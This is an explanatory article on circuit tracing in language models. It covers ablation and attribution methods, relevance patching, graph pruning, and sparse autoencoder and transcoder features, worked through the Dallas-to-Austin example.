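# Circuit tracing in large language models: the city-to-state circuit and the number of circuits in a model

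## What a circuit in a language model is

Circuit tracing is a method for studying how a neural network arrives at an output. A researcher picks something the network does, looks for the internal parts responsible for it, and measures how strongly each part influences the next. These parts and the influences between them form a circuit. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute and how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine by taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each piece does, and testing it. No design document describes the algorithms inside a network, because developers design only the training process that produces them.

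In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". Most people would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A network might also take two steps, if processing "Dallas" leads to internal activity that represents Texas, and that activity helps produce "Austin". Or it might go directly from Dallas to Austin through an association between the two names, which appear together in a great deal of text. Both routes lead to "Austin", so a researcher cannot tell from the answer alone which one the network used.

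Before the Dallas prompt, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unmentioned middle step, which they called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether an indirect mention of Stevie Wonder raised the model's internal recall of him, and then whether raising that recall made the model draw more on what it had learned about his mother. For some types of relation, the two-step route appeared in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models improved only on the first. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) adds that when the subject and the answer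 often occur together in the training data, a model can answer correctly by direct association, without combining the two steps, so a fair test has to exclude such questions. The Dallas question clearly has this problem. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both the direct and the two-step route in the same answer, a claim that only makes sense if one can examine the parts inside the model.

### The parts inside the model

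A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. The models at issue here are transformers. In a transformer every token position has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a running sum. It starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP block:

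stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Blocks add to the stream and never overwrite it, so a block in a late layer can use what an early block added without the layers in between having to pass it on.

Attention blocks move information from one position to another. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last word, "is", so anything it computed at "Dallas" must reach "is" through attention. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head draws on earlier positions in its own pattern. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

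An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It projects the stream into a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function there, projects the result back down, and adds it to the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, read before the final projection, and its activation is its value on a given input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with learned features, which are units that a separately trained dictionary extracts from the model's activity.

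After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit of "Austin" is 4 higher than that of "Sacramento", the model gives "Austin" about 55 times the probability. Researchers often measure a behaviour by such a logit difference because it isolates one choice from everything else the model might have produced.

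### Nodes and edges

The word "circuit" came into this field from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. In one of their circuits, a neuron that detects curves in a given orientation gets positive weights from simpler curve detectors in similar orientations and negative weights from those in opposing ones. Another circuit detects dog heads. It has mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both.

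In *Zoom In*, the edges of a circuit are the network's weights, which are fixed by training and are the same for every photograph. This definition fits a transformer less well, because the attention pattern changes with the prompt, and so does the strength of the connection between, say, a neuron at "Dallas" and a neuron at "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that suits language models: a circuit is a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a model's behaviour on a specific task or dataset. Its nodes are individual units such as neurons or features, and its directed, weighted edges represent how much one node causally influences another. "Sparse" means the circuit contains only a small fraction of the available nodes.

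Under this definition, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so each neuron supplies ten candidate nodes in a ten-token prompt. The neuron has the same weights at all ten positions, but its activation differs, and it may matter a great deal at "Dallas" and not at all at "capital". Both nodes and edges may also depend on the input. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the parts that represented Texas may drop out of the circuit, even though the model's weights have not changed. A circuit for a whole dataset is therefore a kind of average. When all the prompts follow one template, researchers can average a node's effect across them at each position. Otherwise, they have to add up each unit's effects over all positions first, which loses the information about where in the prompt the unit had its effect.

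The researcher also chooses the nodes, which can be neurons, whole attention heads or entire MLP blocks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states in its definitions that the graph depends on the network's architecture and the level of granularity the user wants. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) goes further and defines circuits as dependent on the method, so they vary with how one draws the graph, selects edges and scores the result. Two groups can therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour without either having made a mistake. The number of circuits in a model is also undefined until someone has chosen the units and cut-offs.

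### Testing a circuit by intervention

A proposed subgraph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing some activations while the model runs and letting the rest of the computation proceed.

Ablation means setting a part's activation to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. The average is usually better because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the model may rely on a neuron or head being at its usual level, so zeroing it can disrupt unrelated behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and switched to averages. Their task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They took the averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Replacing an activation with its average removes only the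 information that varies across the chosen inputs, so they removed the information about which name was at each position but kept the fact that a name was there.

Steering means multiplying or overwriting an activation to see whether the output changes as predicted. Arora and colleagues multiply the activations of a group of neurons by a factor α. Setting α to zero is a zero ablation, setting it to one leaves the run unchanged, and a negative value pushes against whatever the neurons normally promote. Steering can test a more specific prediction than ablation can. If the neurons represent Texas, suppressing them should make the model output the capital of another state. If the output became nonsense instead, that would be evidence against this interpretation.

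Two scores sum up how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, supplied the form of them that Arora and colleagues also use. Write *m* for the average of the chosen measure, *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit, *M∖C* for the model without the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Then:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

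completeness = (*m*(*M∖C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when one ablates everything outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when one ablates the circuit itself. Its ideal value is 0, so a lower score is better.

Suppose the measure is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", and that the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. With only the circuit intact, the score is 3.2, so faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. With only the circuit ablated, the score is 0.4, so completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. These are shares of a logit difference, not of correct answers. The full model gives "Austin" about 55 times the probability of "Sacramento", the circuit alone about 25 times, and the model without the circuit only 1.5 times. Faithfulness also depends on the baseline.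 If the fully ablated model had scored 2, because the average activations already made "Austin" more likely, the same 3.2 would give a faithfulness of only (3.2 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 0.6.

Wang and colleagues use a toy case to show why the second score, completeness, is needed. In it, a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1 and may think the search is finished. But when the researcher ablates that circuit, the other still produces the answer, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible value.

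"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the drink with "Mary". To find it, the researchers worked backwards from the logits. They swapped in a head's activation from a sentence with different names, along selected paths only, and measured how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Some heads detect the repeated name ("John"), others turn attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over.

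Wang and colleagues set a stricter test of completeness than the one above. Ablating any subset of the circuit, in both the circuit and the full model, should leave the two performing alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave no cause for concern, but a search for subsets that would fail the test found some where the two performances differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire effect. Later researchers have mostly gone back to the simpler score, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives as a reason that a small sample of subsets can mislead. However, the simpler score checks only one subset, the whole circuit.

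Faithfulness can also be hard to interpret, because the score can be read as a "share of the behaviour" only when it falls between 0 and 1. GPT-2 small also has heads that make the correct name less likely, so a circuit without them could in principle score higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values far below and far above 1 for circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and values of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

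### From heads to neurons

Interventions of this kind are slow because testing every edge separately takes one run of the model per edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at around 10,000, even when the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Automating the search saves the researcher time but still takes a run for each measurement. If the nodes are individual neurons, each counted once per token position, the number of runs soon becomes impractical.

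Gradients reduced the computation needed. A gradient is the rate at which an output would change if a particular internal number changed slightly, and a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives this rate for all the internal numbers at once. Multiplying each rate by the size of the intended change estimates the intervention's effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes how this method can score every edge in the graph with two forward passes and one backward pass.

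Marks and colleagues then used gradient estimates to build circuits from learned features and, for comparison, from single neurons. In their tests, the version that needed the least compute agreed well with real interventions over most of the model but understated the influence of the earliest layers, so they used a slower version to correct this. Because the estimates are approximate, researchers usually use gradients to choose the nodes, then ablate parts of the original model to measure the circuit's faithfulness and completeness.

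## How attribution traces influence through a model

The most direct way to find a circuit's nodes is to ablate every part of the model in turn, but each ablation takes a forward pass, or one run of the model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total, so a 20-token prompt has about 9 million nodes. At 100 runs a second, ablating them one at a time would take a little over a day for that one prompt. Testing every edge would take far longer, because there are about 20 trillion pairs in which one neuron could influence another.

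Attribution replaces these runs with the gradient estimate, which needs only one backward pass for all the nodes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, set out both the exact quantity and the approximation. They compare an original prompt *x* with a variant *x′*, which might have "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The effect of a node *n* on a measure *m*, such as a logit, is the change in *m* when the researcher runs the model on *x* but overwrites *n* with the value it has on *x′*:

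effect(*n*) = *m*(*x*, with *n* set to *n*(*x′*)) − *m*(*x*)

The approximation multiplies the change in the node by the gradient of the measure on the original prompt:

estimated effect(*n*) = (*n*(*x′*) − *n*(*x*)) × ∂*m*/∂*n*

If the gradient is 1.5 and the node's activation would fall by 2, the estimate is that the measure falls by 3.

Often there is no natural second prompt, and researchers compare each activation with zero instead. They also flip the sign, so that a positive score means the node pushed the measure up:

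attribution(*n*) = activation of *n* × ∂*m*/∂*n*

This would be exact if the measure depended linearly on the node, but in a language model it rarely does. For example, SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks, multiplies its input *z* by the sigmoid σ(*z*), a number between 0 and 1. For an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope at that point is 1.09, because raising the input also raises the sigmoid. Input times gradient is therefore 2.18, which is 0.42 more than the neuron's whole output.

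Gradients can also understate an input's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In a deep model such errors accumulate. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.006 between the gradient estimates and the real effects of overwriting activations.

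### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to stop relying on the gradient at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues average it along the straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*. For the *i*-th input of a function *F*, the integrated gradient is:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the actual input. In the example where the output goes flat, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. For the SiLU neuron, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.88, so the score is 1.76.

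Both scores are correct because the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores of all the inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Its name in the literature on relevance propagation, "conservation", avoids confusion with the unrelated completeness score of a circuit.

Researchers can't solve this integral analytically for a language model, so they approximate it by averaging the gradient at several points along the path. Each point requires its own forward and backward pass, so using more points takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calls, while Arora and colleagues use 10. Fewer points give a rougher approximation. Suppose the function is a product of two factors, 2 × 3, and the baseline is zero for both. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the gradient with respect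 to the first factor is 3α. Its average over the path is 1.5, so the first factor gets 2 × 1.5 = 3, and by the same reasoning the second also gets 3. With ten sample points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the average is 1.65, so each factor gets 3.3 and the total is 6.6 instead of 6.

The original method assigns credit to inputs, so it must be adapted for internal neurons, such as one in layer 15. Arora and colleagues list several ways to do this. Conductance keeps the path from baseline input to actual input and, at each step, multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation. A variant called IG-inputs averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the total change in activation, which gives nearly the same result if the activation changes at a steady rate. IG-activations, which Marks and colleagues introduced, keeps the input fixed and moves the internal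 activation from its baseline value to its actual one. If only one neuron's activation is moved, this integral equals the exact effect of setting that neuron to its baseline. On some functions, the variants give different answers even with infinitely many steps.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers, which starts with the output score and works backwards. At each layer, a rule divides each part's score among the parts that fed into it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use these rules in place of the ordinary gradient to estimate the effect of overwriting an activation. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method around the same time, apply it to single neurons.

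In practice the rules amount to a replacement model, a version of the network in which certain quantities count as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass stays as it was, so on the prompt in question every activation and every logit is the same as in the original. The score of a node *v* is then:

RelP(*v*) = *v*(*x*) × ∂*m*(replacement model, *x*) / ∂*v*

With a second prompt for comparison, *v*(*x*) − *v*(*x′*) takes the place of *v*(*x*). For a model like Llama the rules are as follows.

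| Operation | What it computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | each coordinate of the stream, divided by the stream's overall size | hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU | *z* × σ(*z*) | hold σ(*z*) constant |
| Attention | a weighted sum of values from earlier positions | hold the weights constant |
| Product of two quantities | *a* × *b* | halve the gradient to each factor |

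The rule for SiLU corrects the attribution in the first example above. With the sigmoid held constant at 0.88, the slope is 0.88, so input times gradient is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which exactly matches the function's output.

Normalisation needs its own rule because the credit an ordinary gradient assigns to its inputs cancels almost completely. Doubling the whole stream also doubles the divisor, so the result doesn't depend on the input's overall size. For example, a stream with two coordinates, 3 and 4, has a root mean square of 3.54, so the first normalised coordinate is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Multiplying each input by its true gradient gives +0.54 to the first coordinate and −0.54 to the second, for a total of zero. If the divisor is held constant, the first coordinate gets the whole 0.85 and the second gets nothing.

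Attention weights also depend on the residual stream, which similarly prevents the attributions from summing to the correct total. Holding these weights fixed credits each earlier position for the information it delivered but not for its influence on which positions the head attended to, a serious omission for some behaviours.

The MLP blocks in Llama and most other recent models are gated, meaning that each neuron's activation is the output of a SiLU multiplied by a second projection of the residual stream. In a product such as 2 × 3, the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so input times gradient gives each factor a score of 6. The total is 12, twice the actual product. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradients, which gives each factor a score of 3. Without it, credit would double every time a path went through a gated block and would be 32 times too large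 after five blocks.

The half rule also helps to explain why RelP needs only one pass. Integrated gradients needs many because the gradient changes along the path. Once the nonlinear parts are treated as constants, a linear stretch of the network has the same gradient everywhere, so one sample gives the average. The gradient of a product still changes, growing steadily from zero at the baseline to its full value at the actual input. Its average is half that full value, so the rule halves the gradient measured at the actual input.

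Total attribution is therefore conserved across layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that at any one layer of the residual stream, the sum of activation times gradient over all token positions *t* and coordinates *d* equals the logit.

Σₜ Σ_d *h*(*t*, *d*) × ∂logit/∂*h*(*t*, *d*) = logit

This holds only if the layers add no constants of their own, since a constant would not be attributed to any earlier part of the model, and Llama's layers add none.

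The replacement model matches the original on one prompt but not on nearby inputs. If the input to the SiLU neuron dropped from 2 to 1, the real output would be 0.73, but the frozen version gives 0.88. Users of the method also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, which ordinary gradients do not require. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that the correlation between attributions and the effects of real interventions rose from 0.006 to 0.956 in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and the researchers tested only small and medium-sized models.

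### A toy Dallas network

A network with a single neuron shows how these scores fit together. Suppose the tokens "Dallas" and "state" both feed a neuron that represents Texas. "Dallas" adds 1.5 to the neuron's input and "state" adds 0.5, so the input is 2 and, leaving out the gate for simplicity, the activation is 1.76. The neuron feeds the logit of "Austin" with a weight of 1.5, contributing 2.64. A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which represents a simple association between the two names, adds 0.6, bringing the logit to 3.24.

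The neuron's attribution is 1.76 × 1.5, or 2.64, which is 81% of the logit. Setting the neuron to zero would lower the logit by the same amount, from 3.24 to 0.6. Attribution and ablation agree here because the path from the neuron to the output is linear.

With the sigmoid frozen, the token "Dallas" gets 1.5 × 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.98 through the neuron and 0.6 directly, for a total of 2.58. "State" gets 0.66. The two scores add up to the full 3.24. With the true gradient of SiLU, they would have added up to 3.87.

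Adding the neuron's 2.64 to the tokens' scores would count the same credit twice, because the neuron only passes on credit that the tokens also receive. Conservation applies to a cut through the network that every path crosses once, such as all the tokens, or the neuron together with the direct path. The scores of all the neurons in a deep model can easily add up to several times the logit without indicating an error.

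### Scores for edges

The same calculation works between two internal parts. The target is now the activation of a later node *t* instead of a logit, and the edge score from a source *s* is:

edge(*s* → *t*) = *v*ₛ × ∂*v*ₜ/∂*v*ₛ

In the toy network, the edge from "Dallas" to the Texas neuron scores 1.32 and the edge from "state" scores 0.44, which add up to the neuron's activation of 1.76. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines edges slightly differently, with the input to a node's nonlinearity as the target, so the two edges here would score 1.5 and 0.5 and add up to 2.

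Edge scores into different targets are hard to compare, because 1.32 units of one neuron's activation may matter a great deal to the answer and 1.32 units of another's hardly at all. Arora and colleagues therefore convert them into what they call attribution flow, which is the share of the target's activation that came through the edge, multiplied by the target's own attribution:

flow(*s* → *t*) = (edge(*s* → *t*) / *v*ₜ) × RelP(*t*)

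For "Dallas" this gives (1.32/1.76) × 2.64 = 1.98, and for "state" it gives 0.66, both in units of the "Austin" logit. The conversion also corrects misleading signs. For example, a neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of −1 to "Austin" raises the logit by 2. A source that accounts for −1.5 of that activation has a negative edge score even though it supports the answer. Its flow is (−1.5/−2) × 2 = +1.5, which has the correct sign.

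An edge can measure either a direct or a total effect. The total effect of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 2.58, while its direct effect, with the route through the Texas neuron blocked, is 0.6. To compute direct effects in a real model, researchers block the gradient at every MLP block between the source and the target. The remaining routes run only through attention heads and the residual stream. There can be many of them between two nodes, but one backward pass adds them all up. Direct effects suit a graph better because total effects would count some influence twice. The 1.98 that reaches "Austin" through the Texas neuron would appear on the path through that neuron and again on the edge from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". Arora and colleagues tried both on a grammar task and found that circuits built from direct effects were more faithful.

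### Building and pruning the graph

To build the graph, the researcher runs the model on the prompt, picks a target at the output, and works backwards. Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits as the target, so that the graph covers the main alternatives as well as the top token. A backward pass from this target scores every neuron at every position. They keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.005 times the target. If the five logits add up to 100, for example, a neuron has to contribute at least 0.5. Then they compute scores for the edges between the neurons they kept.

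The choice of target affects which neurons are kept. A neuron that adds 1 to all five logits scores 5, although it doesn't favor any of the five tokens over the others. A neuron that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers "Sacramento" by 1 scores 0 if both are in the top five, although it favors one answer over the other. If the target were the "Austin" logit minus the "Sacramento" logit, the first neuron would score 0 and the second would score 2. The cut-off as written also keeps only positive scores, so it drops a neuron that lowers the top five logits, however large its effect.

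One backward pass from the output scores every node, but scoring edges takes a backward pass from each target node in the graph. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active units. For long prompts, they limit it by keeping a queue of nodes, always expanding those that so far appear to influence the output most and leaving the rest unexplored. Tracing this way still takes far less compute than ablation. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four GPUs.

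Ameisen and colleagues, whose nodes are learned features and not neurons, found that a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. They prune by influence along all paths, direct and indirect. For each node they take the absolute values of its incoming edges and rescale them to add up to 1. In the toy network, 81% of the input to "Austin" comes from the neuron and 19% directly from "Dallas", while the neuron gets 75% of its input from "Dallas" and 25% from "state". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is therefore 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.75, or 0.80, and that of "state" is 0.20. If *A* is the matrix of these shares, the total over paths of every length is:

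*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. They weight the result by the probability of each output token, rank the nodes, and keep the top ones that together hold about 80% of the influence. Then they do the same for edges with a threshold of about 98%. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and ending up with a graph that a person can read. Because they use absolute values, a node that suppresses the answer can survive the pruning. On the other hand, two large inputs that cancel each other out will both look important.

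### Where attribution and ablation disagree

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by ablating every feature in them and measuring the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. That is fairly good, but the sample is small and part of the agreement is built in. They note that in their interventions generally, freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on the next nearly certain to match the graph, so the informative test is whether the indirect effects on later features also match.

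Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output is min(1, *a* + *b*), the sum of two inputs capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either input lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output unchanged. Ablating one input at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient is also zero when both inputs are 1, because the sum is above the cap.

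When both inputs rise together from zero, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5. The output rises until the inputs reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so the average gradient is 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method gives the same scores. It replaces the gradient of each nonlinearity with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference point. But if the IG-activations variant moves *a* while *b* stays at 1, it gives *a* a score of zero, in agreement with ablation.

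For the product 2 × 3, the ablation effects instead add up to more than the output. Setting either factor to zero removes the entire 6, so the two effects total 12, while the attributions are 3 and 3. In general, the effects of single ablations add up to too little when parts can substitute for each other and to too much when the parts only work together. Attribution divides the actual output among the parts, so it cannot show on its own which of these is the case.

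Language models contain backup components. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads took over when researchers knocked out the name mover heads. A gradient computed on the undisturbed run does not show what those backup heads would do after the knockout.

How to divide credit is partly a matter of convention. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because the smaller input determines the output along the whole path. The Shapley value, a rule from economics that averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Ablating either one lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either of the first two results seems "somewhat subjective".

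One argument for integrated gradients is based on axioms. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, which strengthens the case, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also concern inputs, and the variants for internal neurons are not guaranteed to satisfy them.

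Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes RelP, can violate this axiom. If the capped sum is written as (*a* + *b*) times a frozen factor of 0.5, each input gets 0.5. If it is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), the ReLU is off and neither input gets anything, because the constant 1 accounts for the whole output. This objection has less force in circuit tracing than in input attribution, because circuit tracing studies how a network computes its answer. Still, these two versions differ only in how the same function is written, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether *a* and *b* belong in the circuit.

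Conservation also cannot show whether the scores in such cases are correct, because a method could conserve the total by assigning all of it to *a*. A better check on scores like 0.5 and 0.5 is to ablate *a* and *b* together in the original model. The output then falls from 1 to 0, a drop equal to the sum of the two scores. Ablating *a* or *b* alone could not reveal this effect.

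## Neurons or learned features as the parts of a circuit

Attribution can score both neurons and a dictionary's learned features, so it does not settle which should be the nodes of a circuit. For several years most people who traced circuits at this level of detail used learned features, because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues dispute that view. In late 2026 researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, went further and argued that people can interpret most neurons as they are.

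### Why researchers turned to learned features

One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a circuit harder to interpret because a high attribution score shows that the neuron mattered, but not whether it mattered as a detector of cats or of cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one that responds to six unrelated token sequences, in contrast to a neuron that responds to French text and is easy to label.

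The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. Each concept has a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a toy example in which two neurons represent five concepts. The two activations can be treated as coordinates on a plane, and the concepts as five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto a concept's arrow tests whether that concept is present. If only "dog" is active, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for the concepts on either side of it and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out "dog" alone.

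The scheme fails when two non-neighbouring concepts are active together. Their arrows partly cancel, so each scores only 0.19, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62. In the Astral Codex Ten example, a network with "dog" and "heart" both active might treat them as "apple". Researchers call this interference. It does little harm if the two concepts rarely occur together, and it is smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons, which has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

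A network should therefore make mainly its rare concepts share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes this pattern in toy models, where the most common and important features get dedicated neurons and features share neurons more as they become rarer. If large models work the same way, neurons would make good nodes for common features such as grammatical number but poor ones for obscure facts.

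### Training a dictionary

If concepts are directions, a researcher can try to recover them with a second, smaller network. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* from the model, such as the residual stream at one position, and converts it into a longer vector *f* of feature activations, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

*x̂* = *D f* + *b*₁

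Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *D* and the two constant vectors to minimise, in the simplest version:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns of *D*, because otherwise training could lower the second term without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

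A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input of an MLP block and is trained to reproduce the block's output, so the first term becomes ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖². This makes tracing easier because MLP neurons lie between autoencoder features in different layers, and their response to one feature depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces the whole block, including its neurons, so with attention and normalisation frozen, a feature contributes its activation times a constant to the input of a later feature.

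Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) is the real MLP output there, the feature activations *a*(ℓ) and the reconstruction *ŷ*(ℓ) are:

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*W*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

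JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses over all layers:

Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(*k* × ‖*d*ᵢ(ℓ)‖ × *a*ᵢ(ℓ))

Here *d*ᵢ(ℓ) is all the output directions of feature *i* joined end to end, and *k* is a constant that the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features, regardless of their strength. If *k* times the length of *d*ᵢ(ℓ) is 1, an activation of 1 adds 0.76λ to the penalty and an activation of 5 adds almost exactly λ. With a penalty on the sum of the activations, the stronger one would add five times as much as the weaker one.

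Letting a feature write to several layers simplifies the graph. When many successive MLP blocks each add a little to the same concept, a separate transcoder for each layer produces a chain of nearly identical features. A cross-layer transcoder can replace that chain with a single feature, but it may also merge steps that the original model performs one after another.

### How closely the replacement models match

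Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features on an experimental 18-layer model, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the transcoders on the 18-layer model by replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's reconstruction and checking whether the most likely next token stayed the same. It did in 50% of cases with the largest transcoder. This share rose with the number of features and was higher than for transcoders trained one layer at a time.

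The researchers made the test harder by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up when all the blocks are replaced, because a distorted output at one layer becomes an input unlike those the dictionary was trained on. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is not close enough to the original to explain its individual outputs.

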